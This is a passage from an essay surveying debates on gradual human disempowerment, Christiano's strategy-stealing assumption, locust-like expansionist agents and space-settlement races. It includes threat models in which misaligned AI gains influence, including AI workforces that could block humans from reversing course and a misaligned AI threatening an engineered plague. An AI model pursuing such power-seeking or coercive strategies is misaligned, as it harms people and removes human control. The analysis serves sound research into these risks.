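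### Why wouldn't the owners change course?

In the discussion beneath the 2019 essay, Carl Shulman argued to Christiano that if AI obeys its owners, they should be able to change its instructions. He thought that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and would largely undo things like manipulative social media feeds. If they had already lost the power to do so, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other and doubted that a long decline in between would be stable.

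Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends the objection to each part of Kulveit's argument. Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the owners of capital, who are human by default and can have AI invest it for them. If AI workers earned wages, copying them would probably push their wages down to subsistence, leaving them nothing to save. If their wages stayed higher, governments could tax away more than half.

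He makes a similar point about culture. Machines may produce most of it, but humans with money choose what to consume. People who fall for harmful ideas or addictive entertainment will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

Davidson's hardest question is why the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen political leaders and company heads, mostly in the United States and China, would control the most powerful systems. They could ask a truthful AI where their rivalry was leading. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, so each side could punish cheating, which makes cooperation much easier to sustain. At worst, Davidson suggests, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI delegates competed, then come out and collect what the delegates had won. He accepts that most people might lose their influence, but he thinks the likely result is extreme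 power for a few humans. He puts scenarios in which aligned AI leaves *everyone* powerless at about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* had reached much the same view, observing that shareholders rarely understand the companies they own but still get most of the surplus.

Kulveit replied that much depends on whom an AI is aligned to. He expects a government's systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally running it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the monarch no longer has real power over customs duties or can spend the proceeds, as monarchs once could. Humans might one day receive income only in the same formal sense that the King receives this revenue. If government AI instead obeyed a president personally, the republic would have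 become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

A critic of the comparison with kings noted that they did not lose power unawares. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. That history looks more like a takeover, or the threat of one, than a gradual drift. Davidson also asked why heads of government wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI systems' goals. Kulveit's example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing the power behind them, but it gives little reason to think they won't notice the loss.

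The reply is stronger on property and culture. Owners depend on a state to enforce their claims. Today, someone who loses their savings can go back to work, but in an economy without human jobs they would have nothing to fall back on. Consumers' wishes are also influenced by other people. Kulveit mentions anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing debate in America, including what Elon Musk thinks, even though their operators have almost no money. Davidson answers that humans would own the machines producing the culture. That is true, but the owner might be a company that makes money from clickbait, and doing what its shareholders want would not protect its readers.

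### When everyone can see the problem

People can notice a problem and still be unable to stop it. One of Kulveit's co-authors, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, claimed that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve important *collective action problems*, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off. Better advisers help people see that they would all gain from cooperating, but the parties may still disagree about how to divide the gains, since there is often no obviously correct split.

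Another author of the paper gave the example of a leader who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI then take over the domain and do as it pleases. If enough leaders accept, the rest may have to do the same, because anyone who falls behind now will have nothing to bargain with later. Davidson thought this sounded like misalignment again, since the leader could instead hand over to an AI that represented the leader's interests. The author insisted that people might make this trade-off knowingly. Both could be right about different cases, though an AI that faithfully serves a short-sighted leader is still aligned with that leader.

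Davidson argues that most of the work can wait because the process is slow, so society will learn more as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help it respond. Clarke thinks a response might come late because companies that benefit will lobby against it, the official statistics will look excellent since those are what the machines are improving, and people will stop learning the skills they would need to take the work back from the machines. Clarke expects that if researchers found that electricity was slowly making the future worse, society would fund more studies and keep using it.

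Clarke's historical parallel is New Zealand, where the Māori were the only inhabitants in 1769. British traders brought guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each chief had good reason to trade. Trade made many Māori better off at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, which they knew would bring more settlers. By 1872 the British had substantial control over the country's future. The case makes it plausible that sensible bargains can add up to a disaster for the people who strike them. But it is a better model for disobedient AI than for obedient AI, because the British had aims of their own and were willing to use force.

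On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like a hundred billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop any attempt to reverse course. Obedient workers would not try to stop it, but people would still depend on them. A country that dismissed its AI workers while its rivals kept theirs would take a serious risk.

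Davidson's objection considerably weakens the idea that all of humanity could lose power while its machines remain loyal, but it does less to rule out a low-value future. A handful of owners could stay in control and still use most of their resources to outdo each other. Davidson also made the best case he could for the view he was criticising, imagining a world with about 20 leading AI companies, several power blocs and AI that doesn't seek power but isn't perfectly aligned either. In that world, people gain an edge over each other by letting AI systems pursue worthless projects of their own some of the time. They then adopt beliefs that excuse this, for example that an AI's wish to make paperclips is as good as any other, or that nothing 20 years away matters. People who want the truth find all this distasteful, so they start fewer AI companies and hold a shrinking share of the economy.

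People could lose control over resources slowly enough that no single year's loss causes alarm. If they gave up 1 per cent of their remaining control each year, they would still have about 37 per cent of their original control after one century, but less than 1 per cent after five centuries. The rate might change, and a society that cared could stop the decline at any point, but the people most inclined to stop it would be the ones losing control.

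Carlsmith refers to *Gradual Disempowerment* when he tries to explain why some people remain afraid even when they imagine alignment solved. He thinks the clearest way to state their concern is that good values are themselves a competitive disadvantage, which alignment does not remove. A truthful AI adviser could tell a scrupulous owner exactly how much her scruples disadvantage her, but she would still fall behind her competitors if she acted on them.

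## Can agents with good aims match their rivals' strategies?

The scrupulous owner falls behind only if her scruples change how she competes. She could instead copy her most effective rival and act on her values after the contest ends. Carlsmith's utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, and his paperclip maximiser, the AI that wants only paperclips, could both compete this way. Both need energy, materials, computers and security, so they would build the same factories, settle the same territory and fight or bargain with the same enemies.

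### What waiting is worth

In the earlier growth example, the spenders used a tenth of their returns on things they valued and fell from 99 per cent of all resources to 1 per cent over 1,006 periods. If they postponed all that spending, they would grow by 10 per cent a period, as fast as the growers, and would still own 99 per cent at the end. They would also be nearly 10,000 times richer than if they had spent along the way. Partial restraint would work almost as well over the same number of periods.

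| Share of returns spent each period | Growth per period | Share of all resources after 1,006 periods |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 9% | 1% |
| A twentieth | 9.5% | 50% |
| A fiftieth | 9.8% | 94% |
| A hundredth | 9.9% | 98% |
| Nothing | 10% | 99% |

Spending just a hundredth of returns would also reduce the spenders' share to 1 per cent, but it would take about ten times as long. If the contest never ended, they could protect their share only by spending nothing, and then they would never get anything they wanted. Waiting makes sense only if spending will eventually be safe, for example because every territory has an owner who can defend it.

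Competition may even favour patient people. Patient investors tend to earn more than impatient ones, so over a long enough period most wealth should belong to people who cared about the distant future all along. Optimists can hope that these people's wishes are mostly moral, since selfish wishes tend to concern a person's own lifetime. Hanson is less reassuring in *On Evolved Values*, where he writes that people may decide to pursue their current values with their current resources, but must accept that behaviour like theirs will make up a declining fraction of the future. His warning applies even to generous acts, such as building a useful bridge, if they set back the long-run reproduction of the traits that led to them. The warning doesn't apply to an altruist who reinvests everything, but she has to postpone projects like the bridge.

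### Why a majority might keep its share

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, turned this idea into a general claim. Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and misaligned AI controls the other 1 per cent. One might hope that at least 99 per cent of the universe will then go to things humans like. This follows if, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a comparable strategy that would gain it about as much influence. Christiano calls this the *strategy-stealing assumption*. If it holds, agents with good aims can copy any winning strategy, so their aims don't put them at a competitive disadvantage. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it.

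The name comes from a proof about board games. In a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then follow the second player's winning plan. Competition among many agents needs different mathematics, which Christiano takes from *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor.

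In Taylor's model, each player chooses an action and receives a share of some total. No share is negative, the shares add up to 1, and the rules treat every player alike. Taylor considers a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, and proves that if it knows how its opponents choose their actions, it can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are.

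For the proof, suppose the paperclip maximiser controls ten of 100 players. The other 90 split into nine groups of ten, and each group chooses its actions by the same method as the maximiser's ten. Because the rules are the same for every player, all ten groups expect the same share, so the maximiser expects a tenth of the total and its opponents expect the rest. Each of the nine groups needs only as much internal coordination as the maximiser already has, and the groups don't have to coordinate with each other.

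Minorities have no such protection. Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number and those who picked the most popular one divide the prize. A majority that secretly settles on a random number will take nearly everything, because outsiders can only guess. A majority's guaranteed share also rises in steps as the majority grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players can't get more than half. Copying a rival's strategy is also harder outside the model. "Buy the land by the river" doesn't help someone who lives in a desert, so a coalition would have to copy the way its rival turns its own circumstances into resources. Taylor admits it isn't obvious how to do that.

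The larger limitation is that the theorem assumes symmetrical rules, which exclude any built-in handicap. It shows that a majority can keep its share if good aims aren't a disadvantage, but it can't show that this condition holds.

Christiano's argument relies on his expectation that groups with different preferences will eventually reach outcomes that no change could improve for everyone. Whose preferences will count most is still open, and today that depends largely on who controls resources. An aligned AI can gather resources just as a misaligned one does, except that the money goes into a different bank account. Some strategies, such as preferring to work with people who share one's values, work only for those with enough allies, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not the reverse.

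One sceptic compared copying a rival's strategy to a duel in which a slow gunman plans to copy a fast one. The fast gunman kills him before he can copy the winning strategy, which is to shoot first. The comparison overlooks part of the claim, which is that an equally good strategy exists and an agent might find it without watching anybody. But the duel does show a real weakness in the claim. If a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources can hide and then destroy everyone else in a single attack, holding the other 99 per cent does little to protect people who don't know they have an enemy.

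### What good aims would weigh

For waiting to work, an agent has to keep its aims through the contest until it can act on them. In space, this adds to what the agent has to send. The fastest way to settle distant galaxies is probably to send out probes that land, build copies of themselves and launch the copies. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy people and its rival wants only to spread. The first has to give its probes an extra instruction to start creating happy people once the expansion is finished.

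One optimist roughly estimates that the extra instruction would barely slow a probe. Each probe needs an AI to run it, star maps for navigation and a library of technical knowledge, which could come to many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction could be as short as an order to obey messages that arrive later, and might add one part in a billion to that data. The data would weigh far less than the engines, shielding and factory equipment, so the instruction might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind a rival's, or about four days at close to the speed of light. Meteorite strikes and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

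The expansion of the universe leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach, which limits how much the first civilisation can lose through a lag this small. Over an unlimited distance, it would eventually lose nearly everything. The instruction should also survive copying without mutating as genes do, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors.

These figures are guesses, but even if they were wrong by a factor of a million, the lag would be only about 10,000 years over a journey of more than 10 billion years, so the conclusion would not change much. The estimate leaves out other things that could matter more. Somebody has to want the instruction enough to include it, and owners must be able to defend the places their probes reach. The probes must also wait until the race is over before using those places. Few people have that much self-control,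 but it may be easier to build into a machine. Most importantly, the estimate covers only the delay from carrying the extra instruction, and a rival might gain speed by doing things that the first civilisation would never want to do.

### When a truce would help

The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser could both lose badly even if neither has an advantage. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of resources. If they race, they use up 80 units on speed and weapons and keep 10 each. If they agree to go slowly, they keep 50 each. Both prefer 50 units to 10, whatever they plan to do with the resources.

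This dynamic is negative-sum, like the arms race mentioned earlier. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these losses, partly because better technology might help rivals make credible promises.

He worries more about contests in which good values are a handicap that no agreement would remove. His main example is the locust-like agent, which wants only to grow and consume. A paperclip maximiser is reluctant to burn fuel because it could make that fuel into paperclips. A locust has no later use for the resources it finds, so when it reaches a galaxy, it might burn the whole thing to arrive at the next one 1 per cent sooner. A utilitarian or a paperclip maximiser could copy this strategy only by destroying the resources it came for.

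If a locust replaces the paperclip maximiser in the example above, a truce offers it nothing. The other two agents saw the 80 burned units as a loss, but the locust wants to burn them. Likewise, a locust that likes building weapons gains nothing from an agreement to avoid an arms race. Refusing to take part in a destructive contest can be admirable when the other side might also refuse, but Carlsmith compares refusing when the rival is a locust to cooperating with a leopard.

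A locust might still accept some bargains, such as a border, if a war would leave it with less to consume overall. But it would go on consuming everything on its own side, so the bargain would save only what the others could hold. How much they could hold, and how often wasting resources would actually make expansion faster, depend on the physics of space travel and on whether territory is easier to defend than to seize.

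Carlsmith concedes that he has given himself an easy task, because he can choose any rival from all possible value systems, and it would be astonishing if good values matched every one of them. He sees hope in the possibility that the rivals that actually arise may include nothing like a locust. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on one scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

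An audience member asked about agents that are only partly like locusts, which would presumably appear before full locusts. Carlsmith replied that the pressure would still run in the same direction. Human organisations offer some support for this. A firm or church that values expansion for its own sake expands readily, while one that expands as a means to something else struggles to grow without compromising its purpose. But this may be due more to poor human planning than to competition. People are bad at working backwards from distant goals, and an organisation that planned better could expand for the sake of its purpose and then return to it.

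### Advantages that good agents may be unable to copy

Christiano lists eleven ways his own assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that developers may not learn to align AI at all. If every smart AI wants paperclips, building one helps only people who want paperclips. Most of the other problems would remain even if alignment were perfect, and several also appear on Carlsmith's list.

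Moral constraints are the most familiar obstacle to matching a rival's strategy. A paperclip maximiser will lie, cheat or steal whenever doing so helps it make more paperclips. Someone who only wants the best outcome can copy this if the stakes are high enough, but someone who thinks lying is wrong in itself cannot. Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that the strategy-stealing idea came from a tradition that judges actions by their results. In that tradition, competitors differ mainly in what they do at the end of the competition. The disadvantage also depends on the rival, since an agent with bad aims may have scruples too.

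An agent without such rules can still have reason to hold back. The most competitive strategy might involve exploiting workers, creating minds that suffer or ruling by terror. The utilitarian counts these harms in the total it is trying to improve, so a victory won this way might not be worth having, whereas the paperclip maximiser is indifferent to them. Liberal countries have done well against dictatorships over the past century, which suggests that decent methods can also be effective. But Carlsmith considers a hundred years a small sample for judging every possible political system.

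Good agents may also have people to protect. Christiano imagines a misaligned AI threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans depend on. The humans' own AI can't make an equivalent threat against a rival with no biological needs. It also can't treat the humans as expendable, because they haven't yet decided what they want and it needs them to find out. But the misaligned AI might be the more vulnerable side, since machines depend on a great deal of infrastructure that humans could attack. As a last resort, Christiano thinks the humans' AI could protect people by putting them into storage and reviving them once the danger had passed, though he thinks most people would hate this.

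People's minds need protecting too. If an AI does whatever its user wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing the user's mind. The user could talk to others only under strict controls, but few people would accept that kind of life. Some values may also spread more easily than others. Christiano suggests that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win converts more easily than a subtle mixture of human concerns. This asymmetry could matter before powerful AI arrives, because it requires only people trying to persuade each other.

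Haste could be an advantage even when it is a mistake. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering, though it might be horrified by the answer, can act while a more thoughtful one is still deciding. Similarly, an agent that doesn't mind risking the whole world can use technologies that careful agents avoid. Christiano doubts that this kind of recklessness matters much, because causing human extinction deliberately seems far easier than causing it by accident, though he notes that new technology could change this.

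Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, commented on the post that humans make mistakes about their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will lose ground to a rival that pursues its aim as well as it can. Christiano replied that people who think car companies sound profitable don't have to ask an AI for anything as specific as starting one. They could ask it to acquire flexible influence and leave them in control. That answer addresses mistakes about how to compete, but people could still make mistakes about what to do with the influence. Christiano worries that they will give their resources to some AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

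Threats are harder to dismiss. Suppose 99 per cent of agents share one set of values and 1 per cent share another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't make a comparable threat because it has the most to lose. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. He is less worried that AI systems with simple, explicit goals might cooperate more easily than humans do, because he thinks people already have fairly good ways of managing shared ventures.

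Finally, humans want many things besides influence over the distant future. If misaligned AI holds 1 per cent of resources and devotes all of it to the future, while humans devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI could end up with nearly 10 per cent of the influence. Christiano sees this as a one-time loss that a majority might recover, for instance by taxing savers. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could eliminate much of the universe's potential value.

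Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. One critic accepted nearly all of his list but concluded that the assumption is so false that nobody should spend time on it. Whether the failures lead to a low-value future depends largely on whether they are occasional or lasting. A group that makes one successful threat gains only part of the future, while a group that keeps growing faster than others can gain almost all of it. Christiano also points out that a majority can stop a dangerous minority without outcompeting it.

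### Can an agent keep its aims while it grows?

Every version of the waiting strategy assumes that the agent who eventually spends the resources still wants what the original agent wanted. This is hard to ensure over a long contest, because the utilitarian will have to redesign itself many times, send copies to distant places and hand its work to more capable successors. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip checking their values and move faster.

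One writer, who puts the probability that competition continues indefinitely above 30 per cent, thinks agents' values could keep affecting how well they compete, because checking that successors share those values takes resources. The usual counterargument is that sophisticated agents will postpone their aims and lose nothing by doing so, but this holds only if they can easily ensure that their successors share those aims. A paperclip maximiser faces the same difficulty, so it and a utilitarian might stay level with each other while both lose ground to agents that value power for any successor, whatever its aims.

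*Value drift*, an unintended change in aims within an agent or between an agent and its successors, already affects people's behavior. Some donors give money away while young because they fear becoming less generous, and some religious people avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. These precautions can make it harder to build up wealth or knowledge. Some colonies that broke away from their parent countries became so powerful that they spread the parent's language and customs more widely than a cautious parent could have. The strongest societies today are not the ones that try hardest to stop their members from changing their minds.

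Carelessness also has a drawback, because a careless agent may gain influence only to pass it to successors that are nothing like it. Competition should therefore favour some intermediate amount of care, probably less where there is plenty of unclaimed territory and speed gives the largest advantage. If that amount doesn't preserve values perfectly, they will keep changing and selection will keep acting on them.

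A critic of this argument thinks the checks would be trivial for advanced AI. An AI that can take stars apart for energy could verify a successor's aims with a tiny fraction of that energy. Because a successor with the wrong aims might turn on its maker, it would be worth using ten times as much energy as seemed necessary and checking everything again. The first few successors might take a lot of energy to verify, but each would understand the problem better than the last, and the aims would be secure after a handful of generations.

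The reply is that alignment gets harder as the mind being aligned gets more capable. A superintelligence could probably align a human-level mind quickly, but it might find another superintelligence as hard to align as humans find their own AI systems. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips may not know how the weights in its neural network produce that goal, so it couldn't simply copy the goal into a new design.

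The two sides disagree about whether checking would reduce careful agents' growth temporarily or permanently. Suppose each generation of careful agents ends up 1 per cent smaller than it would have been without the checks. If this loss stops after five generations, the careful agents keep 95 per cent of their size relative to careless rivals. If it continues for a thousand generations, they keep about 0.004 per cent. Human history offers little guidance, because parents have never been able to choose their children's values directly. Christiano worries less about drift between human generations than about other kinds, partly because he thinks later generations may be wiser. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, after which handing over to a new generation would be optional.

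Supporters of good aims can keep up with their rivals only if they start with a large share of resources and are patient enough not to spend it. They must also be able to copy most winning methods without defeating their own purpose, and pass on their aims with losses too small to add up to much before the contest ends. The pessimistic case requires only one rival with a lasting advantage that others can't or won't copy, but that rival has to come into existence and survive while it is small. If it began with a millionth of all resources and grew by 10 per cent a period while everyone else grew by 9.9 per cent, it would need about 15,000 periods to reach half, and the majority would have that long to notice and stop it.

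## Would a race to settle space reward waste?

Nearly all usable matter and energy lies outside the solar system, and nobody owns it. The Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars. If competition determines who gets them, it will determine most of the future, however well people manage things on Earth. Space would also give a locust-like agent its best chance of outrunning everyone else.

### Hanson's wildfire

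In Hanson's 1998 model, space is empty apart from scattered "oases" such as stars. A small craft, called a seed, lands at an oasis, builds a colony from local material and later sends out seeds of its own. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis. Colonists differ in what they want, and each colony decides how long to stay, how fast and tough to make its seeds, and how far to send them.

Suppose a colony has resources R to spend on seeds that cost C each, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey. The number of seeds that arrive is then

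G = R / (C × A).

A longer stay raises R, faster or tougher seeds raise C, and a longer flight raises A. The colonists at the frontier will be those whose descendants cover the most distance per year, counting the years spent growing at each stop. Their G must also be at least 1, or their line would die out.

Selection pushes G, the average number of new colonies each colony founds, down to exactly 1. Suppose frontier colonies wait until they can launch 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. A colony that launches 100 seeds earlier will still found one new colony on average, and will found it sooner. Its descendants pull ahead, and by the time the slower colonies' seeds arrive, the best oases are taken. Eventually each frontier colony grows enormously, uses everything it has to make seeds, and leaves a single successor.

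Some colonists fall behind through bad luck. They inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they mostly hurry to catch up and build nothing lasting. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up the resources that support fast growth and leave whatever takes too long to exploit, perhaps including most starlight. The region behind the frontier would therefore contain little value but plenty of unused raw material.

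That leftover material gives some reason for hope. Hanson concedes that he did not work out what slower waves of settlers with different preferences would do. A second wave moving at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would cover about half the volume in the same time, and settlers in no hurry might live well on what the first wave left behind.

The result assumes that colonies are free to act on their varied goals, that enough generations pass for selection to work, and that nobody owns a star before reaching it. In a 1998 mailing-list exchange, Wei Dai questioned the last assumption, suggesting that nearby colonists could punish anyone who took a star claimed by someone else. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch such a cheat would rise roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead. Wei Dai also wondered whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between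 rival regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so he treats the wildfire as what happens if they fail to coordinate.

### What burning a galaxy would buy

Carlsmith's locust burns a galaxy to travel 1 per cent faster. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is 1 per cent faster than a rival travelling near the speed of light arrives about ten million years earlier. If both set out from the same place and the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the faster one wins every distant galaxy. The question is whether burning galaxies could make a probe that much faster.

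Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated how much energy it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They imagine machines dismantling Mercury over about 31 years and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors. Fixed launchers then fire probes, each carrying a 30-gram self-replicating device and a rocket for braking. Slower probes can reach fewer galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away.

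| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Launch mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Time the swarm needs to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody knows how to build most of this equipment, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit their fission rocket is optimistic. But replacing the 30-gram device with one weighing 500 tonnes would raise the longest time in the table only to about 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with a journey of billions of years.

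On these figures, a locust would have little to gain. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed can never go more than about 1 per cent faster. Reaching 99.99 per cent would take several hundred times as much energy, partly because the probe would need a much heavier braking rocket, but the swarm around one sun could collect that energy in a little over a month. A locust that burned an entire galaxy could go at most about 0.01 per cent faster than that.

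Burning more fuel might not give a side any advantage in the race, because dust and radiation limit the speed of any probe. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that at about 99.7 per cent of light speed, thin interstellar gas would heat a metre-wide cube to the melting point of iron. A long, narrow probe could go faster, but once both sides reach the limit, extra fuel makes neither of them faster.

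Fuel matters more when probes are slow. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a star 200 light-years away. The richer group leaves at once at 83 per cent of light speed and takes 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 per cent, which would take 361 years, but if it first gathers resources from nearby stars, it can arrive after 214. It has to spend between seven and 40 years gathering. The richer group could have done the same, so gathering first doesn't favour locusts. Sandberg finds that the resources worth spending on speed are a very small part of what the settlers can reach, and he concludes that fast settlement need not waste much.

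Carl Shulman argued on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that the incentive to burn resources also fades with time. Early on, a faster probe can found a long line of colonies, so even settlers who wanted to create happy lives would burn some resources for speed. As the reachable galaxies fill up, each gain in speed wins less territory, and those settlers would stop burning resources for speed well before the end. Locusts would keep burning resources they already held for almost no extra territory.

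Armstrong and Sandberg also cast doubt on Hanson's assumption that settlement would take many generations. Reaching a far galaxy takes longer than reaching a near one but hardly any more energy, so probes can fly directly to their targets. Two or three generations would be enough to reach nearly every star, which leaves selection very little opportunity to act.

Geometry also limits the advantage. A civilisation spreading at a steady speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time. If two civilisations spread in opposite directions and one is 1 per cent slower, it always holds about 97 per cent as much volume as the other. In the earlier growth example, by contrast, a gap of one percentage point eventually left the spenders with almost nothing. The slower civilisation still loses wherever the two compete for the same galaxies. Because volume grows slowly, settling space could only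 delay a return to subsistence incomes, as Bostrom argued. Between the thousandth and two-thousandth years of expansion, the volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubled every century would grow about a thousandfold.

Sandberg sees two ways for a race to become wasteful. First, when rivals have reached top speed, each can still improve its odds by sending more probes, which can use up any amount of resources. Second, settlers may spend their resources too soon, because they have no reason to save what they expect others to take. Sandberg cites work suggesting that a civilisation could get up to 10^30 times as much from its resources by saving them for the far future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation per unit of energy.

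### Could settlers hold what they reached?

*Defence dominance* means that holding territory or resources takes much less effort than seizing them. If it applies to star systems, locusts keep only what they reach first, and their neighbours can live as they please. Otherwise, because locusts enjoy building weapons, everyone within their reach has to arm against them.

Sandberg assumes that settlers can keep what they claim, partly because a defender who is about to lose could destroy the resources and leave the invader with a net loss. He notes that this threat deters only invaders who came for the resources. It might not deter a locust that doesn't care whether it or the defender burns them.

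The most detailed recent argument for defence dominance is Millidge's *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), which Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours retold in 2026. In its scenario, two technologically mature civilisations each control a whole galaxy, and the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart. The attacker has three main weapons.

- Lasers arrive without warning and, in Wiblin's figures, could deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or planet whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.
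- Projectiles at 90 per cent of light speed can steer towards a moving target, but the defender may have about 250,000 years to see them coming. Space is so empty that a sideways push from a laser is enough to make them miss.
- Invasion ships have to slow down. A passage from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that they must carry fuel for braking, which takes still more fuel to accelerate. Their exhaust would also be visible for thousands of years.

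A careful defender would therefore move its population into billions of drifting habitats, watch for incoming objects and destroy any self-copying machines that got through. Wiblin concludes that even a paperclip maximiser would make more paperclips by staying at home than by invading, so whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. He makes an exception for attackers who value destruction for its own sake.

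Millidge warns that he is not a physicist. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that a laser beam would spread out far more than he assumes, that deflecting a heavy projectile would take much more than a nudge, and that some ships could brake with magnetic sails instead of fuel. It still concludes that he is probably right, partly because beam spread mostly hurts the attacker. Its most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equally strong civilisations, which makes a stalemate much more likely. A locust that had already taken a thousand galaxies would be stronger than its opponent.

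Millidge's argument also depends heavily on distance. Neighbouring stars are often a few light-years apart, so an attacker's information would be a few years old instead of millions of years old, and reinforcements could arrive within decades. Young colonies would lack the dispersed habitats and sensors that protect a mature civilisation. The case for defence is therefore much stronger between settled galaxies than between new colonies in the same galaxy, where a race would begin.

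A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The second number follows from the first if locusts destroy everything when attack is easier and nothing when defence is. But even if borders are secure, locusts keep whatever they reach first. If that were a tenth of all resources, the expected loss would rise to 28 per cent. The commenter still wanted serious precautions while the question remains open, and named two other dangers of comparable size. A rush to launch could disadvantage people who want to think first. And someone with few resources might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and that borders could not stop.

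Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that defenders would win a war in space, and his response is "Wow". His scepticism seems right when that confidence is well above the commenter's 80 per cent, because the published arguments are a handful of essays about technology nobody has built.

### Who gets which stars

If defence does prove stronger than attack, the initial division of the stars could last indefinitely. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers three ways to divide them. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement begins keep that power. An auction favours whoever is richest at the time. A principled procedure could avoid both problems, but a misguided procedure's results would last just as long as a good one's. Owners might later trade or give away star systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily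 on the initial one.

The methods also differ in how much they waste. First arrival rewards speed, so rivals may use up much of a galaxy's value in the race to reach it. An auction avoids this waste because the winner's payment goes to someone who can use it. However, a locust might outbid everyone because it has no other use for its wealth. An agreed rule could exclude locusts or give every person a share, if enough powerful groups accepted it before anyone left.

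The timing matters because launches could require very little energy. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a group that wanted only a thousandth of the reachable galaxies could collect the energy it needed from a full solar swarm in about eight seconds. The low energy requirement that makes burning galaxies pointless also makes cheating easy, and Hanson's point about the resources needed to catch cheats applies once their probes are on the way. Sandberg warns that bad ground rules, or none, could cause major waste after settlers lose contact with one another.

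Forethought expects that widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Access to space may be very unequal by then. On a Forethought podcast in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Even without a blockade, an early lead could grow, because the leader would claim scarce orbits, gain more practice and start building with material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. In Sandberg's analysis, if rivals start together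 and can see each other's plans, the group with the most resources can reach every target first.

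## Does natural selection apply to AI systems?

In Hanson's argument, frontier colonists grow hastier over time because hasty colonies start new ones sooner. In Bostrom's, uploads that outsource mental functions spread because they get more work done. Both arguments depend on selection acting on minds roughly as it acts on animals. But engineers deliberately design AI systems, test them and withdraw the ones that misbehave, so a theory of wild plants and animals might not apply to them.

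The theory itself doesn't depend on DNA, or even on life. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions:

- *Variation.* The members of a population differ from each other.
- *Inheritance.* New members tend to resemble the ones they came from.
- *Differences in success.* Some variants leave more successors than others.

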